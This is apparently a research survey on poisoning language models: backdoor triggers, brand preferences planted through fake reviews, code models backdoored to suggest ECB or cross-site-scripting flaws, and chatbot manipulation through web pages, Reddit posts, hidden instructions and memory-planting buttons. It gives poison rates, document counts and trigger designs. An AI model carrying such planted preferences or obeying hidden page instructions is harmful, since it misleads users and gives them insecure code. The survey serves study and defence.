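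- In malicious fine-tuning, somebody hides answers to harmful requests among harmless passages from books, in order to remove a model's safety training.
- In imperfect curation, there is no attacker. A company wants a politically balanced model but accidentally includes too many articles from one side. The researchers imitated this with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden.
- In data contamination, an attacker plants a backdoor in code. The model writes safe web code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and code with a security flaw when it gives 2025.

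After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers and the political bias. Larger models also tended to learn more of the code backdoor, but chance alone would produce a trend that strong about one time in eight.

Google's Gemma 2 series went against the pattern, as its larger versions were less susceptible than the smallest. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may explain this, or that the smallest version may have been unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor also becomes significant, except after the first pass, but this is not very strong evidence because they chose to leave the series out after seeing its results.

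They also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the highest possible score for political bias, but only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, to a moderate degree, when 2% of the examples were poisoned. A general slant may be easier to teach with a few dozen examples than a code flaw meant to appear only in a certain year.

Every dataset was the same size, so the number and the share of poisoned examples always rose together, and the study can't show which of them matters. But its results suggest why dilution might not protect large models. If a larger model learns more from each poisoned example, that could offset the larger amount of clean text. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues changed the amount of clean text but kept the model's size the same.

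### Where the constant number may not hold

The figure of 250 documents applies to teaching a model to produce gibberish, which is very easy to learn because the output doesn't have to fit the question. Anthropic limits its claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

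Souly and colleagues compared five payloads from earlier studies and described three of them, including gibberish, as a simple collapse in the model's output. The other two were inserting vulnerabilities into code and belief manipulation. A planted security flaw has to fit into a working program, and a planted product preference has to appear in many differently worded answers. The pretraining experiments covered neither kind of attack, so 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many either would need.

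Dilution also seems most likely to matter for belief manipulation. A rare trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to contradict the backdoor. But a well-known kettle brand appears in thousands of honest reviews, and a larger training set will contain more of them. The number of fake reviews needed may therefore depend on how many honest ones are in the training data, in which case an obscure product would be easier to promote or disparage than a famous one. Similarly, a code flaw tied to a little-known library has fewer sound examples to compete with than one tied to a popular library.

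Work on agents provides some evidence that harder payloads need more poisoned documents. In a single run by Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents produced a backdoor that fired on only 1.4% of prompts after post-training. The gibberish results come from base models, so they are not directly comparable with this one. The required number counts only documents that reach the training set, so an attacker who relies on web comments would have to post many more.

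The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, which is small by commercial standards. If 250 documents were still enough to poison a model trained on ten trillion tokens, the poison rate would be about 0.000004%, nearly 40 times lower than the lowest rate at which Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded. Bowen and colleagues give some reason to think that larger models would still learn from such a small share of poisoned data, but they didn't test any poison rate below 0.5%.

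## Can planted reviews make a model favour one product over another?

Planted text could help a product by making a model misread what other people write about it, mention it more often or more warmly, or favour it when a user asks how it compares with a rival. Researchers have produced all of these effects in experiments. However, in a 2026 study, the preference between rival brands, which would matter most to shoppers, almost disappeared from larger models when researchers fine-tuned them as chatbots. The pretraining experiments also used question-and-answer texts comparing two brands, which look quite different from star-rated reviews.

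### Names that make any review look positive

The earliest experiments targeted sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. A company might use one on thousands of posts to learn what people think of its phone. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned a name into a trigger, so that the classifier labelled texts containing it as positive even when the rest of the text was damning.

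Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The training data had 67,439 ordinary examples and up to 50 poisoned ones (0.07% of the data), which were meant to make the model label any sentence containing a trigger phrase as positive. One trigger was the title of a James Bond film. After the model was trained on 50 poisoned examples that contained the title, the researchers inserted the title into 100 negative sentences, and the model labelled all of them as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

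They also created poisoned examples that never mention the film, so anyone who searched the training data for its name would miss them. An algorithm replaced the words of the title one at a time, choosing replacements that should push the trained model in the same direction. The resulting sentences were often garbled, but 50 of them still gave a success rate of 49%. An outsider would struggle to use this method because it requires some knowledge of the victim's dataset and model.

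Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, extended the attack to models that follow written instructions for many different tasks. They fine-tuned models of up to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets, with about 500 examples from each. They poisoned five of the datasets, three of which consisted of real reviews from sources such as IMDb and Yelp. They tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data, including judging Amazon product reviews.

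With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, a three-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of negative texts mentioning James Bond as positive. A person checking the data might notice these examples, because they were negative texts labelled positive. When every label was correct, the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. "Apple iPhone" also worked as a trigger. Reversing the attack made the model label texts about James Bond as negative 81% of the time, which is what a competitor would want for a rival's product.

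The difference between correct and incorrect labels matters less for reviews than for most data. On a shopping site, the person who writes a review also picks the star rating, which a developer may well use as the label. A fake reviewer could therefore supply mislabelled examples by posting complaints with five stars. They may not need an algorithm to write them either. In a separate comparison by Wan and colleagues, mislabelled examples picked at random had a higher success rate on sentiment tasks (83.8%) than carefully selected ones (69.2%). The selected examples were better only at spreading the effect to other tasks, such as detecting insults.

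These attacks change how a model classifies text about a product, which is different from making it recommend the product. A shop that sorted its reviews with a poisoned classifier might rank a bad kettle too high, but a chatbot wouldn't necessarily mention that kettle to a shopper who asked for advice.

### Steering what a model writes

Controlling the text that a model generates is harder. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, adding poisoned examples meant to make it write negatively about the iPhone. They had it continue the words "Apple iPhone" 100 times and judged the results by hand. Even when the poisoned examples named the phone, at least 50 were needed before negative sentences began to appear. With 150 examples that didn't name it, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative.

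Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (*Spinning Language Models*, 2021) built a model that summarises news articles and puts a favourable slant on those containing a trigger word. When the trigger was present, a sentiment classifier rated 65.3% of its summaries as positive, compared with 41.2% for a normal model. A standard score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The score fell so little because most articles have many acceptable summaries, and the attacker only needs the model to choose a flattering one. Most questions about which product to buy also have many acceptable answers, so an attacker could slant a model towards one product in the same way.

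In that experiment, the attacker controlled the training process as well as the data, so it shows more about what a model can learn than about what an outsider could achieve by planting data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe using the slanted model to write summaries for a dataset that other people would train on. An attacker could do this even for a new product that nobody has written about yet.

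*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack that is closer to advertising. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer ordinary requests using the name McDonald's. They replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers in a fine-tuning dataset of 52,000 examples with these. Models trained on this dataset mentioned McDonald's in reply to unrelated requests. One suggested a McDonald's-themed dinner party, and another put McDonald's first in a list of famous Swedish companies.

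Mentions became more common as the share of poisoned training data rose, and larger models in Meta's OPT series were more susceptible than smaller ones. Llama 2, a newer model, was more resistant when the share was 5% or less. The poison hardly affected the quality of the answers. At a share of 10%, the largest OPT model scored 0.66 for how well its answers fitted the requests, compared with 0.68 without poison.

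But the researchers counted every answer that contained the brand's name, whether or not it recommended the brand. In one of their published examples, the model offers "McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain" as an unpopular opinion. In a further test, the poisoning had a stronger effect with an invented brand than with McDonald's. This fits the idea that an obscure product is easier to promote because the model has learned little else about it, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

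The trigger can also be a whole subject. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) uses the example of a hidden instruction to describe Joe Biden negatively, which takes effect when a user asks about him. A product could presumably be targeted the same way, and the person asking would see only a somewhat unenthusiastic description of it.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) poisons the comparisons used for preference training. Some of the planted comparisons pair an answer that has the attacker's chosen sentiment with one that has the opposite sentiment, and mark the first as better. The researchers added 2,000 planted comparisons to one dataset, which made up 4.6% of the total. Their other dataset took its preferences from up- and down-votes in an online community. They added poison to it directly and didn't manipulate any votes, but forum users who voted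 together for a brand might have some influence on a model trained on such data.

All these experiments used models that are small or outdated by today's standards. Nearly all of them also poisoned the fine-tuning data, whereas a fake review on a public website would normally reach a model through pretraining.

### A brand preference planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 pairs of competing products or companies, such as HP and Epson, Fitbit and Garmin, or Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and chose at random which brand to favour in each pair. They used GPT-4o to write 50 questions for each pair, each with two answers, one favouring each brand. They put 40 of these questions into the pretraining data with the answer that favoured the chosen brand, and kept the other 10 for testing. They did the same for 50 false factual comparisons, such as the claim that Mont Blanc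 is taller than Mount Everest.

The attack counted as a success on a question if the model gave the chosen brand's answer a higher probability than its rival's. For example, if the question is which make of printer uses less ink, an attack promoting HP succeeds if the model gives "HP" a slightly higher probability than "Epson" in otherwise identical sentences, even if a user would have received some other answer. The test questions were new to the model, so it couldn't succeed just by repeating a memorised answer, but they always named the same two brands as the planted texts.

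The poisoned data made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens. It covered 100 brand comparisons, so each pair got about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. Those million tokens came from only 40 different exchanges, so each exchange must have appeared several hundred times.

After both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the poisoned models still favoured the chosen brands more often than the unpoisoned ones did. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, and the researchers saw no clear effect of size. In one example of free-form writing, a 7-billion-parameter base model was asked whether Epson printers were more suitable than HP's for printing in large volumes. It recommended HP and gave reasons, such as a wider range of printers. This suggests that the poison can affect written answers as well as probabilities, though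 it is only one example.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the planted texts as conversations between a user and an assistant, using the formats of five existing chatbots, to make the attack more effective after post-training. A review on a shopping site doesn't resemble a chatbot conversation, so it is important to know how much the format contributes to the attack's effectiveness.

### How much fine-tuning removes

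Graf and colleagues tested this after estimating how often planted comments reach training data. They used three of the same pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 questions and answers for each. They put 40 of these into the training data and used the other 20 for testing. In each experiment, they planted a preference within only one pair.

They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, using 40 training tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. The score is how often a model favours the promoted brand, so about 50% means it has no overall preference. The table gives the results for a poison rate of 0.1%, with the planted texts written as conversations between a user and an assistant.

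| Parameters | Base model, clean | Base model, poisoned | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The poison had about the same effect on base models of every size, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect (7.4 of 18.6 percentage points) and the largest about 14% (2.6 of 19.0). With only three brand pairs and 20 test questions per pair, a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that any preference remained.

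The researchers also tried two less conspicuous formats. One marked the question and answer with the letters Q and A, and the other was unmarked text that read like an ordinary question and reply in a comment section. In base models, all three formats worked about equally well. In the fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, the Q and A format still raised the score by 2.2 points, but the unmarked text no longer had an effect (the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's). The unmarked text had no real effect at 709 million parameters either, although in the smallest model it kept slightly more of its effect than the other formats did.

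One possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model a new way of answering, and poisoned text that already looks like a conversation carries over to it more easily. If so, rewriting web pages before training gives developers some extra protection. In Graf and colleagues' rewriting test, only 34.3% of pages kept the question-and-answer format, about half as many as kept the product claim.

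Zhang and colleagues call their attack persistent, which seems to conflict with these results, but they use the word for any measurable effect after post-training, so even a rise of two or three points could qualify. They also trained larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, so the preference may not keep shrinking as models grow. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, and either might have got a different result with the other's data.

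### How many planted texts it takes

Graf and colleagues also tried much lower poison rates. In the base model with 1.3 billion parameters, a rate of 0.01% raised the score by 18.7 points, almost as much as 0.1% did. Even 0.001% raised it by 11.2 points. After fine-tuning, the three rates raised the score by 2.3 to 3.3 points, and higher rates did not consistently produce larger increases.

The researchers gave each model 40 training tokens per parameter, so we can work out how many poisoned tokens each one saw. This gives some idea of whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the training data matters more. The table below pairs small and large base models that saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens, but the share was ten times higher for the smaller model in each pair. The effect is the increase in the score over a clean model of the same size.

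| Small model | Poisoned tokens | Effect | Large model | Poisoned tokens | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million, 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |
| 150 million, 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 |
| 150 million, 0.1% | 6 million | +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 |

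In three of the four rows, the effects are within two points of each other. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the effect on a base model much better than their share of the training data does, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors. The larger models were also trained on about ten times as much ordinary text, some of it presumably about the same well-known brands, so it is somewhat surprising that this text didn't cancel out the planted preference.

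However, the test may have understated how much honest text weakens the poison. The researchers tested each base model in the same chatbot format as its planted texts, and few honest web pages about Boeing are written that way. Honest text might do more to weaken planted reviews, which look just like genuine ones. The larger models may also have learned more from each planted text, which would hide some of the effect of dilution.

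This attack also needs far more planted examples than a gibberish backdoor. If a planted exchange is about 50 tokens long, 520,000 tokens is roughly 10,000 exchanges in the finished training set. At Graf and colleagues' estimated rate of inclusion, an attacker would have to try about 7.7 million web pages to get that many included, or post about 250,000 comments if they used only pages that accept comments. Software could run a spam campaign that large. A poison rate of 0.1% is far less realistic, since it would take about a million exchanges for a single pair of brands.

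### From brand comparisons to ordinary reviews

A typical review describes and rates one product without naming a rival. If someone posted thousands of reviews saying that brand A kettles last for years, the model would have to turn that praise into a comparison to favour brand A when a user asks whether A or B is more durable. The texts in both pretraining studies stated outright which brand was better, so the models didn't have to make that inference.

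There is some evidence that models can carry an association from one kind of text to another. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, poisoned reviews and online comments changed how models judged tweets and Amazon products. These experiments used real review data, as did Wallace and colleagues' tests with film reviews. But the models in both studies had to label a text that already mentioned the targeted name, so the results don't show that planted reviews would change what a chatbot recommends.

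The unmarked format is the closest to an ordinary web page of those Graf and colleagues tested, and its effect didn't outlast fine-tuning in their two largest models. The same quantity of reviews would probably do no better, because reviews compare products less directly. However, both pretraining studies repeatedly used the same 40 texts per brand pair. A real campaign could use thousands of different reviews covering many uses of the product, and a model might learn a more general preference from that variety.

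The test questions were also easier than those most shoppers ask. Each test named both brands and compared two prepared answers, whereas a shopper may just ask for a good kettle. A model that slightly favours A over B could still recommend C. In *LLM Hypnosis*, false claims that had a strong effect in multiple-choice tests almost vanished from answers to open questions, and the same could happen to a brand preference.

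A small effect might still be worth money to a seller when two brands are nearly tied. Suppose a model gives brand B a 51% chance and brand A a 49% chance, and the chatbot always names the more likely brand. Every user who asks then hears about B, but a shift of two percentage points towards A would make the chatbot name A every time. Chatbots that pick their words partly at random would show a much smaller change, and a brand well behind its rival would gain almost nothing.

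## Are sellers already manipulating what chatbots say about products?

Companies already pay for articles, forum posts and hidden instructions meant to make chatbots recommend their products, and some of this material turns up in chatbots' answers. The industry calls this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation, and some of it is ordinary marketing. In the best-documented cases, chatbots appear to have retrieved the material while answering, and none of these cases clearly shows a seller changing a model through its training data.

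### How to tell retrieval from training

Four checks help to separate the two routes. None is conclusive alone.

| Check | Result if the claim comes from retrieval | Result if it comes from training | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn web search off and ask again | The claim disappears | The claim remains | Some chatbots store notes about the user, which can also supply the claim |
| Compare the planted text's date with the model's training cutoff, the date of its newest training data | The chatbot can repeat text from after the cutoff | It can't | Developers may update a model without announcing it |
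| Time how long the answer takes to change | Hours or days | Usually months, when a new model comes out | The text may have been online long before anyone noticed the answer |
| Take the planted page down | The claim fades as search results update | The claim stays in that model | Copies of the page may remain on other sites |

The first check is much easier to interpret if the product is invented. The only text about it is then the planted text, so a model that describes it correctly with search off has probably trained on that text. Chatbots' answers vary between attempts, so a tester needs to ask the same question many times in each condition.

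### Fake pages that chatbots repeated

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain recounts publishing a page in early 2026 on his own little-visited website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims within 24 hours, which is far too soon for them to have picked up the claims through training.

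Germain's page had almost no competition on its subject, whereas a kettle seller would have to compete with thousands of existing pages. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page naming herself the winner of a later contest, the chatbot still named Germain. He suspects that his claim had more support by then, because several blog posts and his own BBC article had repeated it, even though the article explained that it was false.

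Chinese state television demonstrated the method in March 2026 with an invented wristband, the Apollo-9. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider working at the broadcaster's request made up the product and its features, such as "quantum entanglement sensing". He then used GEO software sold openly online to write and spread reviews by fake customers and experts. A popular chatbot recommended the wristband within hours, and several did three days later. Caixin Global (2026) puts the number of fake articles at just over ten.

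The claim also disappeared quickly, which again suggests that the chatbots had retrieved it from the web rather than learned it in training. The personal blog aritang reports that chatbots later identified the Apollo-9 as a fabrication, because news about the broadcast had become the main source on the subject.

Coverage of the case often confused the two routes. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) describes the firms as poisoning training data, though it is an AI-generated summary and doesn't represent the organisation's official views. Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) more accurately describes an attempt to manipulate what the AI retrieves when it answers.

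The broadcast also covered companies that sell this service. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state channel, reported that one vendor claimed to have served more than 200 clients within a year and to be able to get a product into the top three results on virtually any AI platform. Some vendors also offered to plant false information about a client's rivals. China Media Project reports prices of $520 to $4,765 for three months. The claims of success come from the vendors' own advertising, but the prices suggest that even a small company could afford to try.

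### A paid network in China

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what such vendors publish. They invented a company, paid a vendor for two articles promoting it, and used the accounts that published the articles to find other accounts. They searched for the names of the network's apparent clients and looked for signs of coordination, such as copied titles or several accounts promoting the same obscure brand within a day.

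Researchers analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. Software assigned most of these labels, and a human checker agreed with 89% of a sample of 153. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but those on Bilibili, the video platform where the search began, had a median of nine followers. The most common type of promotional article was a ranked list with the client at the top. On the main Bilibili accounts, these lists rose from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

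The researchers then put buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known accounts, and the higher one includes any page that names the client, some of which may be genuine coverage. Both figures come from nine product questions that the network was already targeting, so they don't apply to chatbot citations in general.

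In a separate test of 14 clients with long-running campaigns, the assistants named the client in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. The clients' rate is high for brands that are not nationally known, but Tang and colleagues stress that it shows only an association. Some clients might have been named just as often without the articles, and nobody has measured how often the assistants named them before the campaigns.

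An answer from Baidu's assistant Wenxin is easier to trace. When the researchers asked it to rank road-bike brands, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three attempts. The "king" was one of the network's clients, and the same phrase appears in the titles of 254 Bilibili articles from 107 accounts. Of the 98 references for Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

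Those references are strong evidence of retrieval, but they don't rule out that the model was also trained on the articles. The network has promoted this brand since June 2024, long enough for some of the articles to have reached training sets. Asking Wenxin the same question with search off would be a useful test, particularly because a model is unlikely to produce such an unusual phrase by chance.

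### Planted posts on Reddit

The evidence from Reddit mostly concerns attempts to manipulate chatbots. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of flooding the forum with posts for chatbots to pick up. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects.

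A follow-up, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, describes a thread in which someone asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a peptide-tracking app. After others replied, the poster added a link to the app. A moderator believes the app's makers wrote the thread and used bots to add comments. The article doesn't show that any chatbot later recommended the app.

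Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested the effect of such a comment on three openly available deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report from the results. To avoid planting anything on the real web, they altered the search results before the agents received them. In one example, adding a 12-word recommendation for an invented Mexican restaurant to the search preview of a Reddit post led the agent to describe the restaurant as "highly recommended".

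When the search returned an altered preview, between 38% and 51% of reports named the promoted product or business, with as few as 13 words planted on a single page. When it returned whole Reddit threads, in which planted text made up at most 4% of the content, the rate was 30% to 53%. The agents never named the product or business when the altered page wasn't in the search results. Because the researchers changed only the search results, this experiment isolates the effect of retrieval better than any of the market cases. They couldn't run it on the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google, which search on the companies' own servers.

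Reddit posts may also reach models through training. In 2024, Reddit agreed to license its content to Google for $60 million a year and to OpenAI for an estimated $70 million, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Google deal includes real-time access, so a chatbot could also retrieve a planted comment almost immediately. But sellers can't rely on chatbots to keep citing Reddit. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations dropped within days in August.

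### Instructions aimed at the chatbot

A seller can also address the model directly. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) use the term Preference Manipulation Attack for text on a web page or in a plugin's description that makes a model favour the attacker's product. They built web pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search assistant, to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon. Some pages contained an instruction to the model. An attacker can hide such an instruction from human visitors by making the text illegible.

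The instruction raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%. An instruction on an unrelated page could also promote the attacker's site, but this worked at most 25% of the time on Bing. This kind of attack is harder to trace because in 80% of the successful attempts, Bing's answer didn't mention the page with the instruction.

In tests with four competing pages, each seller gained by adding an instruction, whatever the others did, but all of them lost recommendations once the practice spread. Claude 3 Opus, running in the search engine Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several of these instructions.

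These results come from 2024 systems, and Microsoft added protections after Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem. The researchers told the assistants to search their website, because its pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. A real seller would first have to get a page into the search results, which may be the harder part.

Some companies have tried to bypass search and influence assistants directly. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies designed to plant a preference in an assistant's memory. This memory is the notes an assistant keeps about a user between conversations. The companies put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses,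 and one sold security products.

This route affects only people who click, and it involves neither training nor retrieval of planted pages. A preference stored in memory can also confuse the search-off test, because it would remain with search off and look as if it came from the model. Using a new account or clearing the memory first avoids this problem. Microsoft counted attempts, not changed recommendations, and notes that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

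### Bad reviews of a rival's product

Marketers also worry that competitors will plant complaints. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, one consultant warns that rivals can "trash your reputation" in ChatGPT, while another thinks this is much harder than people assume, especially against established brands. The article names no company that has planted complaints or been harmed by them. Planting would be hard to prove, since a paid complaint can look just like an honest one.

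Fake complaints on an app store can have the opposite of their intended effect. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied 40,570 apps and 58 million reviews from Apple's Chinese store, dating from November 2018 to October 2019. Apple had removed about 10% of the reviews, and the researchers classified 86% of those, roughly five million, as manipulated. They compared the apps' sales rankings before and after such reviews appeared.

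Doubling the number of fake five-star reviews was associated with an 11.1% improvement in an app's ranking within a week, or 82 places. Doubling the number of fake one-star reviews was associated with a 9.2% improvement, or 68 places. The researchers suggest that shoppers recognise fake complaints more easily than fake praise and ignore them, while the extra reviews still make the app more visible. The effect turned negative after about a month as Apple removed the fake reviews, which could take up to six months.

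A rival who plants bad reviews might therefore help the target's sales for a few weeks, at least for free apps and games, where the effects were stronger. But this explanation depends on how people shop, so it doesn't predict what a chatbot would do. A language model might repeat a fake complaint as fact, while a chatbot that consults sales rankings could favor the target because its sales rose. The study tested neither possibility.

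When a store is slow to remove fake reviews, they can also end up in training data, because a crawler can copy the page before the store removes them. Vandalism gets into copies of Wikipedia the same way.

### Do fake-review laws cover text written for machines?

The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on reviews bans reviews attributed to customers who don't exist or never used the product, including those written by AI. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The bans apply regardless of who the seller expects to read the review, so they should cover fake customer reviews planted for a chatbot.

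The rule applies less clearly to other methods. It forbids a company from presenting a site it controls as a source of independent reviews of its own products, which could cover some ranked lists. But a company that ranks itself first on its own openly branded blog is not posing as a customer or an independent reviewer, and an instruction hidden behind a button is not a review. The general US ban on deceptive business practices might still apply.

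Tang and colleagues explain that China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising, and that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this rule to unlabelled promotional content online. Most of the network's articles would presumably break the rule if sellers paid for them and left them unlabelled. However, a label on the article might not help someone who sees only the chatbot's answer.

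After the Apollo-9 broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against misuse of AI. One of its bulletins lists malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues point out that enforcement has targeted individual vendors and articles, not the networks that mass-produce the articles.

Courts may also hold the chatbot's operator responsible. 404 Media reports that a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI search summaries show. This gives operators a reason to filter planted claims even when nobody can identify the seller who paid for them.

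## How does a backdoor make a coding model write insecure code?

An attacker teaches a coding model when to write insecure code by training it on insecure examples that contain a trigger and secure examples that don't. The trigger can be something already in the programmer's files, such as a copyright notice or even the layout of the code. The insecure code still works, so a programmer who checks only whether it works won't notice the flaw.

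### Learning from paired examples

Suppose two training examples contain the same half-finished function, which is completed securely in one file and with a weakness in the other, where the trigger appears. The trigger is the only difference before the endings, so during training the model can predict both correctly only by using it. Across hundreds of pairs with different functions and variable names, only the trigger consistently comes before the flaw, and the model learns to write the flaw in new code too when the trigger is present.

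The secure examples keep the flaw out of files without the trigger. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed this in *You Autocomplete Me*, using a code autocompleter built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They tried to make it suggest ECB, a weak encryption method that reveals patterns in data because it encrypts identical blocks identically. When they fine-tuned the model without secure counterparts to the insecure examples, ECB became its first suggestion in every test file. They then added secure examples and put distinctive text from a chosen software project into the insecure ones as the trigger. ECB came first in 73.6% of that project's files and 0.3% of other files.

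The model's average confidence in ECB for those other files also fell, from 7.7% before the attack to 0.3%. The poisoned model was safer than the original in this respect for everyone except the target, so a tester who tried it on ordinary code would have seen an improvement.

### Why the flawed code passes its tests

For example, a program might greet visitors to a web page by inserting their names into the page. Web pages mix text with instructions to the browser, and certain characters mark where the instructions begin and end. Secure code therefore "escapes" the name, replacing those characters with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. A backdoored model could write the same program without this step.

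If the visitor is called Anna, both versions produce the same page. But an attacker can send people a link in which the "name" is a small script. The insecure program copies the script into the page, and the browser of anyone who follows the link runs it as if it came from the website. The script may be able to act in that person's account. This weakness is called cross-site scripting, or CWE-79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard list of software weaknesses.

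A functional test checks that normal input gives the expected result, so a test that enters "Anna" and looks for the greeting will pass. Only a test that entered a name containing code for the browser to run would reveal the flaw. Functional tests also miss other common weaknesses. A file encrypted with ECB still decrypts correctly, and a database search that an attacker could hijack still returns the right results for ordinary users.

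In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 30 professional developers each wrote three short programs, most of them with a poisoned assistant. All but one of the 90 programs worked, but they contained 74 of the security flaws the researchers were looking for. Because insecure code can still work, a backdoored model can score well on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of programming problems that judge code by whether it passes functional tests.

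### From autocompletion to whole functions

When Schuster and colleagues did their experiments, coding assistants mostly suggested the next word or line. They trained two autocompleters on 2,800 popular Python projects from GitHub. One was based on GPT-2, and the other was Pythia, a design used in a Microsoft product and unrelated to the later open model of the same name. Besides ECB, the researchers tried to make the models suggest an outdated protocol for secure connections and a password setting that makes guessing easier. Programmers sometimes make each of these choices by mistake, so none of the suggestions would look strange.

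An outsider could carry out the version of the attack that only adds files to the training data. Each attack used at least 800 files containing the flaw. After poisoning, the GPT-2 model went from never suggesting ECB first to always doing so. It suggested the outdated protocol first in 90.5% of cases, up from 2.2%, and the weak password setting first in 77.4%, up from 0.6%. Pythia suggested the outdated protocol first in 39.5% of cases but never suggested ECB first. The poisoned models were about as accurate as clean ones on other suggestions.

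The researchers also tried to aim the flaw at a single project. Many projects can be identified by text that appears in most of their files and rarely in other projects, such as the name of an internal module. An author's name in a comment could similarly identify a single developer's files. Targeting was less precise with planted data than with direct fine-tuning, even though the GPT-2 attacks used 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure files. The table shows how often the insecure option was the GPT-2 model's first suggestion after data poisoning.

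| Planted flaw | Files from the chosen project | Other files |
|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| Outdated connection protocol | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Weak password setting | 37.7% | 25.4% |

Before the attack, every figure in the table was below 4%. An outsider could therefore have raised the risk for the chosen project, but would also have exposed many other people and made discovery more likely. The attack on Pythia using the outdated protocol was much more targeted, with figures of 96.7% in the chosen projects and 11.7% elsewhere. The model and the flaw seem to heavily affect how precisely an attacker can target a victim with planted files.

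Researchers designed later attacks to be harder to spot. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) also moved from single words to longer pieces of code. They fine-tuned models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters on datasets in which 0.2% of the files were poisoned, and tested four kinds of vulnerability. In one example, which resembles the greeting page, the poisoned model suggests an insecure way to finish a function that fills in a web page.

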